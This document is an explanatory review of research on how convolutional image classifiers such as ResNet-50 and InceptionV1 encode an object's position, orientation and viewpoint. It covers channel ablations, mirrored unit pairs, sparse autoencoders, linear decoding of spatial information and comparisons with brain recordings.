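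Sorting the channels by P_j, from largest to smallest, gives the ranking.

For regions of the image, Islam and colleagues made a separate ranking. They selected photographs with pedestrians only in the left half and kept the sign of each difference:

Q_j = (1/N_left) Σ_i (r_j(I_i) − r_j(Ī_i))

A high Q_j means that the channel is more active when the pedestrians are on the left. Repeating the procedure with pedestrians on the right ranks the channels for the right half. Switching off the channels ranked for one half of the image impaired segmentation in that half more than switching off those ranked for the other half did.

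Q_j matches the definition of tuning more closely than P_j does, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If mirroring raises a channel by 1 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the signed average is 0 but the absolute average is 1. The overall ranking needs absolute values because a car may start on the left in one photograph and on the right in another. As a result, P_j also gives high scores to channels that merely fluctuate. It also doesn't detect tuning to height, because mirroring a street left to right leaves the sky at the top and the road at the bottom.

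A more serious difficulty is that mirroring changes which way things face. A channel that responds to cars pointing left will activate less when the photograph is mirrored and the cars point right, even if every car was in the middle of the frame. To address this, Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with a copy of the network whose filters they had also mirrored. In one check, they ran each photograph and its mirror image through the mirrored copy. In the other, they ran the original photograph through both networks. Silencing channels according to these rankings gave similar results to before.

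The similarity is not reassuring, because both checks amount to the original measurement. Mirroring the picture and all the filters together mirrors the feature map, and a mirrored feature map has the same mean. With F for the pooled activation in the original network and F̄ for the one in the mirrored copy,

F̄(I) = F(Ī) and F̄(Ī) = F(I)

The first check computes |F̄(I) − F̄(Ī)| and the second |F(I) − F̄(I)|. Both equal |F(I) − F(Ī)|, except for small misalignments caused by strides. A channel that responds more strongly to cars pointing left therefore ranks as high in the checks as it did originally. Moving the photograph sideways would change the cars' position but not their direction, although it would also push part of the scene out of the frame.

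### What happens when the top-ranked channels are silenced

Islam and colleagues next set the top-ranked channels to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it still labelled the pixels. They used mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels with that label in both the network's output and the correct answer, divided by the number with it in at least one of them. The ratios are then averaged over the classes. The table gives the results in per cent.

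| Channels silenced, out of 2,048 | Top-ranked for position | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

Silencing the top 100 channels lowered the network's score by 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 for 100 random channels. With 500 channels, the losses were 9.3 and 3.5 points. The gap appeared in the left, centre and right of the image. Islam and colleagues also silenced successive blocks of 100 channels, and blocks near the top of the ranking generally did more damage than those further down. Importance therefore seems to decline gradually rather than divide sharply between position channels and the rest.

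The comparison with random channels does not account for differences in average activation. In networks that replace negative activations with zero, such as ResNet-50, the difference between two activations cannot exceed the larger one, so a channel that is nearly always close to zero can never rank high. If one channel averages 2.0 and changes by 10% when the photograph is mirrored, its difference of 0.2 ranks above that of a channel that falls from 0.1 to zero, even though position (or direction) entirely determines whether the second channel is active. The top of the ranking therefore favours strongly active channels, while a random sample includes many faint ones that the network can easily do without. Some of the extra damage could come from losing activity in general. Random channels with the same average activation would make a better baseline.

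Silencing tests would be most relevant to location-tuned units if they were done on object recognition. Islam and colleagues write in their conclusion that suppressing position channels also does more harm than the alternatives in networks trained for object recognition, but neither the paper nor the supplement reports such a test on an image classifier. The closest is an experiment in the supplement, where they silenced 100 channels at a time in three pedestrian detectors. Lower scores are better, and the figures cover all pedestrians.

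| Detector | Intact | 100 random channels silenced | 100 top-ranked channels silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 30.34 | 31.92 | 34.36 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 26.89 | 27.17 | 28.57 |
| CSP | 37.57 | 38.05 | 38.82 |

Silencing the top-ranked channels harmed every detector more than silencing random ones, but the size of the effect varied. Faster R-CNN's score worsened by 4.02 points, against 1.58 for random channels, and CSP's by only 1.25, against 0.48. In a separate category for heavily hidden pedestrians, CSP's score improved slightly, from 41.35 to 41.24 (lower is better). Cascade R-CNN's score worsened by 1.68 points, although the experiment removed well over a third of the 256 channels in its representation.

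Detectors have to output the coordinates of a box around each pedestrian, and segmentation networks have to label pixels in the right places, so both presumably use position. A classifier outputs only a name, so its answers may not depend on the positional information in its penultimate layer. Researchers could test whether they do by ranking the 2,048 units in that layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by how strongly they encode position, silencing the top ones and measuring classification accuracy. The ranking would also show where unit 278 stands.

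### Training a network to depend less on position

If positional information in r makes a classifier's answers unstable, reducing it should make them steadier. Islam and colleagues tried this with a training method that they call AugShift. It takes two crops of the same photograph, which show the object in different places, and computes the pooled representations z₁ and z₂. The quantity that training minimises is

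L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + λ · MSE(z₁, z₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the usual penalties for wrong class scores on the two crops, MSE is the mean squared difference between the representations, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

They then shifted test pictures by a random distance, up to 8 or 16 pixels in each direction, and counted how often the network gave the same answer as before. They also tested BlurPool for comparison, an existing method that blurs feature maps before reducing their size. The table shows the percentage of unchanged answers for each network, all of which are versions of ResNet-18.

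| Pictures and largest shift | Ordinary training | AugShift | BlurPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 pixels | 90.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 pixels | 70.1 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet, 8 pixels | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 87.4 | 88.2 | 88.8 |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. AugShift did not reduce accuracy there, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. On ImageNet it rose from 69.7% to 70.1%. In the supplement, Islam and colleagues extended the ImageNet test to shifts of up to 64 pixels with ResNet-50, and AugShift outperformed ordinary training throughout that range.

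A network that gives steadier answers may still encode position. The penalty applies to every difference between the crops, including an ear cut off at the edge of the frame. A network can also reduce the penalty without discarding any information. If it halves all its activations and doubles the classifier's weights, the scores stay the same and the mean squared difference falls to a quarter. Some of the gain may also come from training on two crops of each photograph at once.

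AugShift gains less than one percentage point on ImageNet at either shift size, so it provides little evidence that positional information in an ImageNet classifier's pooled units has much influence on the labels it assigns. Islam and colleagues suggest that networks trained on large collections of high-resolution images already learn some invariance from the data. The shifts are also proportionally smaller, since 8 pixels is a quarter of the width of a CIFAR image but less than 4% of the width of a standard 224-pixel ImageNet crop.

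## Units tuned to an object's orientation and viewpoint

Global average pooling preserves orientation, so orientation-tuned units need no special explanation, unlike location-tuned units. A channel that is active wherever a dog's head faces left has a high mean for a left-facing dog anywhere in the frame. How much orientation information reaches the penultimate layer therefore depends on the learned weights.

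### Turned pictures and turned parts

Wehrheim and colleagues measured the rotation of a whole picture from the affine map, and the angle of a part, such as an ear, from an ellipse fitted to it. They searched all 2,048 units of ResNet-50 for those that changed a part's angle most. The unit that most changed the snout's angle also changed the nose's angle considerably. For the ear, they ranked units separately by their effect on its angle, area and elongation. The rankings overlapped somewhat, but the set of units differed for each measure.

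The usual way to get the ellipse's angle is from the spread of the part's pixels. With σ_xx and σ_yy for the variances of their horizontal and vertical coordinates, and σ_xy for the covariance, the long axis lies at

φ = ½ atan2(2σ_xy, σ_xx − σ_yy)

An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so a level snout has the same φ whether it points left or right. The angle is also unreliable for round parts. If a nose has a horizontal variance of 101, a vertical variance of 100 and no covariance, its long axis is horizontal. Swapping the two variances would turn the axis by 90 degrees, although the nose would barely change. Wehrheim and colleagues found that labelling errors occur mostly at the edges of parts, and they argue that such errors matter little if they are consistent across a sequence of pictures. But for a nearly round nose, even a small inconsistency could change the angle greatly.

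A dog can also change the angle of its snout in the picture by turning its head towards the camera. Suppose the snout stays sloped down by 20 degrees as the head turns. Let ψ be the horizontal angle between the head's direction and the camera, so that 90 degrees is a full profile. Ignoring perspective, the snout's slope in the picture is arctan(tan 20° / sin ψ).

| Head's angle to the camera (ψ) | Slope of the snout in the picture |
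|---|---|
| 90° (profile) | 20° |
| 45° | 27° |
| 30° | 36° |
| 10° | 64° |

When the head turns from profile to 30 degrees, the snout's slope changes by 16 degrees, although nothing has rotated within the picture plane. The affine map would show almost no rotation, because most of the matching points are on the body and the background, which stay where they are. A unit can therefore rank high for snout angle without affecting the rotation of the whole picture.

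Snout length helps distinguish the two movements. Tilting the head sideways doesn't change the snout's length in the picture, while turning it from profile to 30 degrees shortens the snout to 58% of its length in profile. A tilt also changes the angles of the snout and both ears by the same amount, which a turn in depth generally does not. Wehrheim and colleagues already measure area, elongation and angle, so they could use these differences to sort their top-ranked units into ones that tilt the head, ones that turn it and ones that move a single ear.

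### Left-facing and right-facing heads in InceptionV1

Besides changing a unit to see its effect in a generator, researchers can trace the weights that lead to it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier that has many units for dogs because it must tell apart about a hundred kinds. Over three layers, they traced two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Negative weights connect the two, so evidence for one direction suppresses the other. Units in a later layer receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

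An invented example shows what such weights do to viewpoint. Let e_L and e_R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let the two oriented units compute

l = max(e_L − 0.8e_R, 0) and r = max(e_R − 0.8e_L, 0)

The next layer could add them, or it could subtract one from the other.

| View of the head | e_L, e_R | l, r | Sum, l + r | Difference, max(l − r, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
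| Left profile | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right profile | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum is the same for both profiles, so a unit that computes it cannot distinguish left from right, while a unit that computes the difference can. Finding a pose-invariant head unit in InceptionV1 therefore does not show that the whole layer has discarded the head's direction, since other units in that layer could still encode it.

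The sum in the example is also lower for the head-on view than for the profiles, so the unit still carries some information about viewpoint. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that units in the fully connected layers of CNNs, near the output, respond similarly to left and right profiles of a face. Some neurons in the macaque brain do the same. The paper attributes this tuning to learning. The invariance is partial because a unit can respond similarly to mirror images and still respond differently to a face seen from the front.

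In the real network, each connection is a small grid of weights, and these grids are mirrored too. The invariant unit responds to left-facing heads on one side of its centre and right-facing heads on the other, so the snouts converge on the same point. Some units respond to a head with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. This precision surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have recognised dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

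Olah and colleagues' evidence consists of the weights, images optimised to activate each unit, and the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. Together these make a good case that the oriented units exist. It is less clear how much the classifier relies on them, because eyes and snouts also influence the later head units through more direct connections. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the circuit by editing the weights, which would help show how much the oriented units matter.

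Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that mirrored pairs of units are common in the middle layers of InceptionV1. They found such pairs for dog snouts, S-shaped curves and people standing beside animals. This makes it more likely that some of the position channels that Islam and colleagues found with mirrored photographs respond to an object's direction rather than its position.

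Later work on other classifiers is compatible with mirrored pairs. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) averaged the filters within each layer of several networks, including VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ResNet-18, and found that most of the averages were highly symmetric about their centres. Mirrored pairs would contribute to this symmetry, because a filter and its mirror image average to a left-right symmetric filter. The averages would also be symmetric if every filter in a layer were itself symmetric.

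### How one layer can hold orientation and the next discard it

The clearest example is a family of about ten curve detectors in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1. They all respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds to a different orientation. When Olah and colleagues rotated a picture that activated one of these detectors, its response faded and the next detector in the family began to respond. The family therefore encodes the curve's orientation by which detector is active.

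The next layer can discard that orientation with a suitable set of weights. Take four detectors, a_0 to a_3, each turned by 90 degrees from the one before, and let a later unit compute

h(p) = Σ_k Σ_q W_k(q) a_k(p + q)

where W_k(q) is the weight on detector k at distance and direction q from the unit's centre p. Suppose each grid of weights is the previous grid turned by 90 degrees, so that W_{k+1}(Rq) = W_k(q), with R for the quarter turn and k + 1 returning to 0 after 3. If the picture now makes a quarter turn about p, the response that detector k gave at p + q moves to detector k + 1 at p + Rq. The new response meets the same weight as the old one did, and the sum h(p) stays the same.

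Olah and colleagues found weights that rotate in this way where curve detectors feed into circle detectors. A circle contains curves at every angle, so the circle unit uses all of them and responds the same way however the picture is turned. Elsewhere in the network they found the reverse pattern, where rotated copies of one weight grid produce a family of oriented units from inputs that have no orientation. In some cases, one layer contains such a family and the next layer partly combines it into units that don't depend on rotation.

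As a check, they trained another network on ImageNet, requiring half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They described its accuracy as abysmal, but it learned curve detectors and several other families that they had already identified in InceptionV1. This makes it less likely that they had read patterns into InceptionV1 that weren't there.

Some units respond to a pattern regardless of its orientation, even in fairly early layers. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) searched for sets of images that all activated a unit strongly but differed from each other as much as possible. One unit in the third block of VGG-19 responded to a dark grid whatever the position or angle of its lines. Another in the same layer responded to a circular shape only in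 the lower half of its field of view. Units in the same layer therefore differed in how invariant they were. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50 had far fewer units that responded regardless of a pattern's exact position.

### From separate curve detectors to one feature

The work on InceptionV1 up to 2020 mostly took one unit at a time, although Olah and colleagues knew that some units respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this problem. They rewrite a layer's activation vector x as a sum of learned directions,

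x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

in which only a few of the strengths f_i(x) are above zero for any picture. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on activations from ImageNet pictures, sampling ten positions per picture. The resulting features filled most of the gaps between the angles that the original curve detectors covered.

A sparse autoencoder learns a separate feature for each angle of a pattern and does not record that these features are rotated copies of each other. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) builds this relation into its method by rotating and reflecting each picture to make 32 versions and taking the activations at the matching position in each. The features are computed from the original picture alone but must reconstruct the activations from all 32 versions, so a curve and its rotated copies can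 share one feature.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and replaced single directions with blocks of directions. One block of 16 directions in InceptionV1 covered curves at every angle from 0 to 360 degrees. They rotated artificial curves, recorded the block's contribution m(θ) at each angle θ, and split it into waves:

m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

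Here a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors. The first wave (ω = 1) accounted for 59% of the variance and has a different value at every angle. The second (18%) repeats every half turn, and the third (12%) repeats every third of a turn. Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why some curve-related units in earlier work responded the same way to an angle and its opposite.

If a unit reads the first wave along one direction, its response to a rotating curve follows a cosine with a single preferred angle. An experimenter who recorded only that unit would correctly describe it as tuned to orientation. The number of orientation-tuned units could then reflect how many directions the network reads out of one shared feature. However, this result is about curves in an early layer. Fel and colleagues only predict that deeper layers will combine the curvature of an outline with its position on the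 object.

### Turning the object and recording the units

Photographs seldom show the same object from many sides, so studies of viewpoint often use computer graphics or a turntable. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered thousands of 3D models, including 1,261 chairs and 485 cars, from 36 directions. For each layer of three early CNNs, they split the variation in activations into parts due to viewpoint and the object's style, plus a residual.

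For example, suppose a unit's activation is 3 for a sedan facing left and 1 for a sedan facing right, and 5 and 3 for a truck in the same two views. The overall mean is 3 and the variance is 2. Averaged over vehicles, the two views give 4 and 2, which have a variance of 1, so viewpoint accounts for half of the total. Averaged over views, the sedan and truck give 2 and 4, so vehicle identity accounts for the other half. The residual is zero because turning the vehicle changes the activation by the same amount for both. A nonzero residual would mean that the effect of viewpoint differed between vehicles.

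Aubry and Russell found that over the last layers, sensitivity to viewpoint declined progressively and the combined effects of style and viewpoint came closer to additive. They applied the same method to a small black rectangle on a white background, varying its position and proportions. The table gives the share of the variance in three successive late layers of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made CNNs popular for image classification.

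| Layer of AlexNet | Position | Proportions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 49.8% | 9.5% | 40.8% |
| fc6 | 45.1% | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| fc7 | 33.9% | 37.0% | 29.1% |

Position still accounts for a third of the variance in AlexNet's fc7, the last layer before the class scores. This result does not apply to ResNet-50, which uses global average pooling, whereas AlexNet's fully connected layers give each cell of the feature map its own weights. The viewpoint result is more likely to apply to ResNet-50, since pooling does not remove viewpoint information.

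The shares are relative, however. If the variance due to viewpoint stayed at 2 while that due to style rose from 2 to 6, viewpoint's share would fall from 50% to 25% without any loss of information about it. The shares also depend on how widely the experimenter varies each property. A falling share therefore shows that a layer gives more weight to other properties, but doesn't show that it has discarded the viewpoint.

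Zhao and Itti (2016), in *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information*, asked whether individual units specialise in pose or in identity. They used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, taken by 11 cameras at 8 rotations, which makes 88 poses. For each unit, they computed how its activation was distributed over the poses and over ten categories of object, and took the entropy of each distribution:

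E = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of the activation that falls on pose or category k. A unit with low pose entropy and high category entropy responds to a few poses whatever the object, so it counts as a pose unit. An identity unit has the opposite combination. Zhao and Itti then correlated the two entropies across all the units in a layer. A more negative correlation means a clearer division between the two kinds of unit.

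Their own network, 2W-CNN, was more clearly divided in this sense than AlexNet, but they had trained it to name the pose as well as the object. AlexNet is the better guide to ordinary classifiers because they trained it on the same photographs with category labels only. Adding pose labels improved object recognition accuracy from 78.5% for AlexNet to 84.8% for the better of two versions of 2W-CNN. Pose units can therefore form when a network is trained to identify pose, and they need not make it less accurate at recognizing objects.

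Entropy detects some kinds of pose tuning poorly. A unit that fired equally in 44 of the 88 poses and never in the other 44 would separate the two halves perfectly, but its pose entropy would be 5.46 bits, close to the maximum of 6.46 for a unit that responded equally to all poses. A left-facing head detector with a broad response could easily be mistaken for an identity unit on this measure.

Zhao and Itti also left mirrored photographs out of the training set, because mirroring creates a pose that has no label. Ordinary classifiers often train on mirrored copies with the same class label, which trains them to give the same answer for left-facing and right-facing dogs. A network can still detect the two directions separately and combine them only in later layers, as InceptionV1 does with its head detectors.

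*Deep Orientation* (Conwell and Alvarez, 2020) describes brain scans of people who looked at eight objects, each at five rotations from 0 to 180 degrees. In V3, an early visual area, rotating an object by 90 degrees changed the pattern of activity as much as replacing it with another object. In LOC, a later area that processes objects, rotation made no significant difference. Conwell and Alvarez set out to find where, if anywhere, such a transition occurs in deep networks. Their comparison follows the same logic as the invariance score for moved objects, on which V3 would score about 0 and LOC about 1.

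More recent work suggests that tolerance to viewpoint in CNNs depends heavily on the views seen in training. Cooper et al., in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found that networks recognised objects in new orientations better when training included more familiar objects, but only if the new orientations were in-plane rotations of familiar ones. This is consistent with a network that learns detectors for separate cases and combines them, since it would have no detector for a view unlike any it has seen.

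### Changing the pose while the class score stays the same

Another way to study viewpoint is to find what can change in a picture without affecting a classifier's answer. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* with a method they call Stretch-and-Squeeze. They chose 77 class scores of ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", and found an image that strongly activates each. An evolutionary algorithm then searched an image generator for pictures whose activations in a chosen layer differed as much as possible from those for the original image, while the class score stayed as close as possible to its original value.

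The results depended on the layer. When Tausani and colleagues maximised the difference in the pixels, brightness and contrast changed most. Maximising it in the third group of convolutional layers mainly changed texture and colour. In the fourth and last group, the resulting pictures tended to show the object from a different viewpoint or to contain several objects. These descriptions are the researchers' own summaries of complex images, but a simple classifier was over 80% accurate at identifying which of the three stages an image came from, compared with 33% for guessing. It was almost perfect when the images came from a ResNet-50 with standard training.

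This is some evidence that viewpoint strongly affects ResNet-50's late feature maps. If those maps were the same for a cup seen from the side and from above, turning the cup would not have helped the search. The class score can still stay nearly constant, because the weights that lead to it can cancel the change in the maps.

Tausani and colleagues measured the difference before global average pooling, so part of it may come from activity that moved to other cells of the feature map, which averaging would cancel out. Maximising the difference in the 2,048 pooled units instead would remove that part. If the cup still turned, the units that changed most would be good candidates for viewpoint tuning, and researchers could test them by rendering one cup from many directions.

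## Position as information spread over many units

Unit 278 may be an extreme case in a large population of units rather than a member of a special class. On the distributed account, the important quantity is how precisely all the entries of r together determine where the dog is. Wehrheim and colleagues found a roughly normal spread of effects across units, and Islam and colleagues fitted a position readout to a frozen ResNet-18. Both results are consistent with this account.

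### Reading a coordinate from units that do not seem to track it

A linear decoder estimates the dog's horizontal coordinate x as

x̂ = Σ_c v_c r_c + a

To fit it, a researcher records r for many pictures with known coordinates, and chooses the weights v_c and the constant a that minimise

Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)² + λ Σ_c v_c²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a regression on 2,048 units can usually fit 2,000 pictures perfectly, even with shuffled coordinates. Only accuracy on new pictures is therefore evidence that the units encode position.

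In an invented example, one unit responds to position and dark fur, another to position and the dog's size, and a third to dark fur and size. With A for the contribution of the fur and B for that of the size,

r₁ = x + A, r₂ = x + B, r₃ = A + B

and so (r₁ + r₂ − r₃)/2 = x.

| Position x | Fur A | Size B | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | (r₁ + r₂ − r₃)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
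| 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

As the dog moves to the right, the first unit's activation rises and then falls, while the second's falls and then rises. Neither looks like a position unit, but the decoder's weighted sum gives the coordinate exactly. The third unit doesn't depend on position. The decoder uses it only to subtract the effects of fur and size, so a large decoder weight does not show that a unit carries positional information.

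There is a limit to how well a population can hide position from tests on single units. Suppose that a decoder is exact and that the other properties of the pictures vary independently of x. Averaging over those properties turns each activation into its tuning curve R_c, and leaves

Σ_c v_c R_c(x) + a = x

If every tuning curve were flat, the left-hand side could not change with x. Exact linear decoding therefore requires at least one unit whose average response depends on position. In the example, the responses of the first two units rise by 1 with each step to the right, but fur and size cause larger changes that obscure the trend. The single-unit and distributed accounts thus differ in degree, namely in how much position affects the best units compared with other factors.

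Many units that each carry weak information about position can together give a useful estimate of it. Suppose that moving the dog across the whole frame raises every unit's activation by 0.2 standard deviations of its variation from other causes. A position estimate from one unit would typically be off by five frame widths, making it useless. If the other variation were independent from unit to unit, an estimate from the average of 2,048 units would typically be off by 5/√2,048, or about 0.11 frame widths.

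### Decoding where a viewer stands in a room

Neuroscientists have long had a version of this dispute. In and around the rat hippocampus, they have found place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot; head-direction cells, which fire when it faces a particular direction; and border cells, which fire near walls. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, argue that such cells could arise in any sufficiently complex system and may have no special role in navigation. They tested the idea on image classifiers, which have no component for navigation.

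Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory in which an agent moved around a square area. At each of 289 locations on a 17 by 17 grid, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees between them. The researchers passed these 6,936 views through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For each layer, they fitted linear regressions to predict the agent's coordinates, heading and distance to the nearest wall, then tested them on locations left out of the fitting.

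All the networks gave much better predictions than guessing at random or always giving a fixed answer, such as the centre of the area. They did so even when the regressions learned from only 30% of the locations, or about 2,100 views. Luo and colleagues plot the errors as a fraction of the area's width but don't list the values. For scale, always guessing the centre would miss by a straight-line distance of roughly 40% of the width.

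In the convolutional networks, decoding position from middle and late layers generally gave lower errors than decoding it from early ones. The exception was the penultimate layer, which matters most for location-tuned units. In VGG-16, it did worse than the layers before it, and in ResNet-50, it improved less than the intermediate layers as the number of training locations grew.

These regressions recover the viewer's position, not the position of an object in the picture. When the agent turns or walks, different furniture comes into view and nearby things look larger. A unit that responds to computer monitors anywhere in the frame will be active when the agent faces the monitor, so it will behave like a head-direction cell. This could happen even in a network that met every premise of the pooling argument. The experiment provides evidence about how networks distribute information across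 units, but it doesn't establish whether r records where a dog is in the frame.

### Place cells in networks with random weights

Luo and colleagues also classified each unit by criteria from neuroscience. For place cells, they mapped a unit's activation over the floor and looked for fields of limited size, no larger than half the area. For border cells, they compared a unit's average activation near each wall with its average in the middle. For head direction, they represented each of the 24 directions by an arrow whose length is the unit's average activation β_i when the agent faces that way, at angle α_i. The directional tuning is the length of the average arrow,

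R = ‖(1/24) Σ_i β_i (cos α_i, sin α_i)‖

A unit that is equally active in all directions has R = 0 because the arrows cancel. A unit that fires only when the agent faces due north or due south also has R = 0, even though its activity carries a good deal of information about the heading.

Many units at every depth of VGG-16 met at least one of the criteria. Most of these had mixed tuning, and a large share responded to both place and direction. Luo and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of units of each type in a layer and how well that layer's activations predicted the agent's location.

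Units of this kind also appeared in untrained networks with random weights. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* explains that comparing untrained networks shows what knowledge is built into an architecture. Here, the untrained VGG-16 had somewhat higher errors than the trained one, but they were still low. The untrained ResNet-50 and vision transformer also supported accurate decoding. A network therefore does not need training on objects to have spatial units or decodable positions.

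Views from neighbouring spots are similar, so even random filters give them similar activations, which change gradually as the agent walks. A regression can estimate position by combining several thousand of these activations, each of which changes differently. Much of the positional information is already in the pixels, and the network only has to preserve it. Fitting the same regressions to the raw pixels would have shown how much the networks add, but Luo and colleagues compared the networks only with the strategies that ignore the picture.

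An untrained network could serve as a control for unit 278. Researchers could fit a new linking network to a ResNet-50 with random weights and check whether any of its units also shift the generated image to the lower right. If some did, the shift would not be a result of training.

### Removing the spatial units

To test whether a few specialised units carried the positional information, Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly they met each criterion, removed the highest-ranked ones and refitted the regressions on the rest. They repeated this with increasingly large shares of the units removed. They report the decoding errors only in plots, but describe the effect as minimal, even after removing a large proportion of the top-ranked units. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. They found the same in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer.

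They then removed the units with the largest weights in the original regressions. This did more damage, and the error grew as they removed more units, but some decoding was still possible after most of the influential units were gone. They conclude that positional information is widely distributed.

Because the regression is fitted again after each removal, it can shift its weight to units it barely used before. The experiment therefore measures how redundant the information is, not which units a fixed readout depends on. In the invented example, no unit is redundant, and removing the third makes exact decoding impossible even though its response does not depend on position. With thousands of units, others can usually substitute for those removed.

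The number of tuned units that remain also matters. Luo and colleagues removed the top units for one property at a time, in layers where tuned units were common. Removing the best place units left many weaker ones, along with units that ranked highly for heading or walls. The new regressions may have succeeded because untuned units carry the information jointly, or because the network has far more tuned units than decoding requires. The second possibility is compatible with the single-unit account if "particular units" can mean thousands of them.

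Adding units would be a more direct test than removing them. A researcher could decode a dog's coordinates from the best single unit in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, then from the best two, then the best ten and upwards, testing each time on new pictures. If the error levelled off after a handful of units, the single-unit account would be largely right. A slow decline over hundreds of units would favour the distributed account.

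### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the work in August 2024 as a reviewed preprint, with an assessment and three reviews. In the assessment, the journal judged the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". Much of the criticism concerns applying results from classifiers to brains. For example, rodents' spatial cells keep firing in the dark, which a model that depends entirely on images cannot explain.

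Some objections apply to the networks as well. The first reviewer pointed out that the virtual room's walls have strong oriented features that differ from view to view, so simple filters might be enough to identify a location there but not elsewhere. The third reviewer noted that few units were tuned to place regardless of heading, and that the border units looked more like detectors for a wall seen from a certain angle. This supports the simpler explanation that the units respond to what is in view. The same reviewer did not consider linear decoding a strong test, because one would expect to be able to decode position from many weakly tuned units.

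The second reviewer argues that training a regression on the true locations amounts to turning the classifier into a navigation system. Luo and colleagues reply that linear readouts are standard in neuroscience, and that decoding also worked on untrained networks, so the readout alone cannot account for the decoding. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the regressions on untrained networks also learned from the true locations. If anything, their success shows how much a regression can do with an untrained network's activations.

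Luo and colleagues describe their work as a cautionary tale and a null hypothesis that researchers should have to rule out before claiming a new cell type. Their data support this better than the stronger claim in the title. They planned to blur the pictures to match rodent vision and to vary the room, which would address the first reviewer's concern. As of December 2025, eLife still listed the preprint as not revised.

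### Where the object is in the picture

Recordings from monkeys are more relevant to the question of where a dog is in the frame. Neuroscientists placed 64 computer models of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables on unrelated photographs, randomly varying each object's position, size and pose. They showed the 5,760 resulting images to monkeys and recorded from V4 and a later area, the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Both areas belong to the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects.

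Linear decoders extracted position, size and pose more accurately from IT than from V4, the opposite of what would be expected if the ventral stream discarded position to recognise objects. The experimenters found the same trend in a network they had trained only to categorise objects, where the top hidden layer gave the best decoding of every property. They also fitted decoders to raw pixels and to a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The experiment in the virtual room lacked controls of this kind.

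Some single sites in IT were highly selective for position. The experimenters averaged each site's activity over all images with the object's centre in a given square, which produced a two-dimensional tuning curve. A population that supports accurate decoding of position can therefore also contain clearly tuned sites.

Graumann, Ciuffi and colleagues (2022), in *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain*, looked more closely at the role of the background. They placed objects from four categories in the four quadrants of an image, on plain grey or on natural scenes with low or high clutter. They trained a linear classifier to tell two locations apart using one category, such as faces, and tested it on another, such as animals. The classifier can succeed only by using a signal that both categories share, and tuning to position also requires a signal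 that is consistent across categories.

In brain scans of 25 people, location was about equally easy to decode throughout the ventral stream when the background was plain. When the background was cluttered, location was easier to decode from LOC, a later object-processing area, than from the early visual areas. In EEG recordings from 27 people, decoding accuracy peaked 140 milliseconds after the image appeared when the background was plain, and 317 milliseconds after when it was highly cluttered.

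Graumann and colleagues then repeated the analysis on CORnet-S, a network trained to categorise objects, whose blocks of layers correspond to areas of the ventral stream.

| Background | First block of CORnet-S | Later blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or low clutter | at or near perfect | at or near perfect |
| High clutter | low | rising with depth |

AlexNet, ResNet-50 and another version of CORnet showed a similar pattern. This is probably because any activity in the lower left corner of a grey background shows that the object is there, while in a busy scene every corner contains edges and textures. A network has to separate the object from its surroundings before a linear classifier can locate it, and training on object categories seems to help with that.

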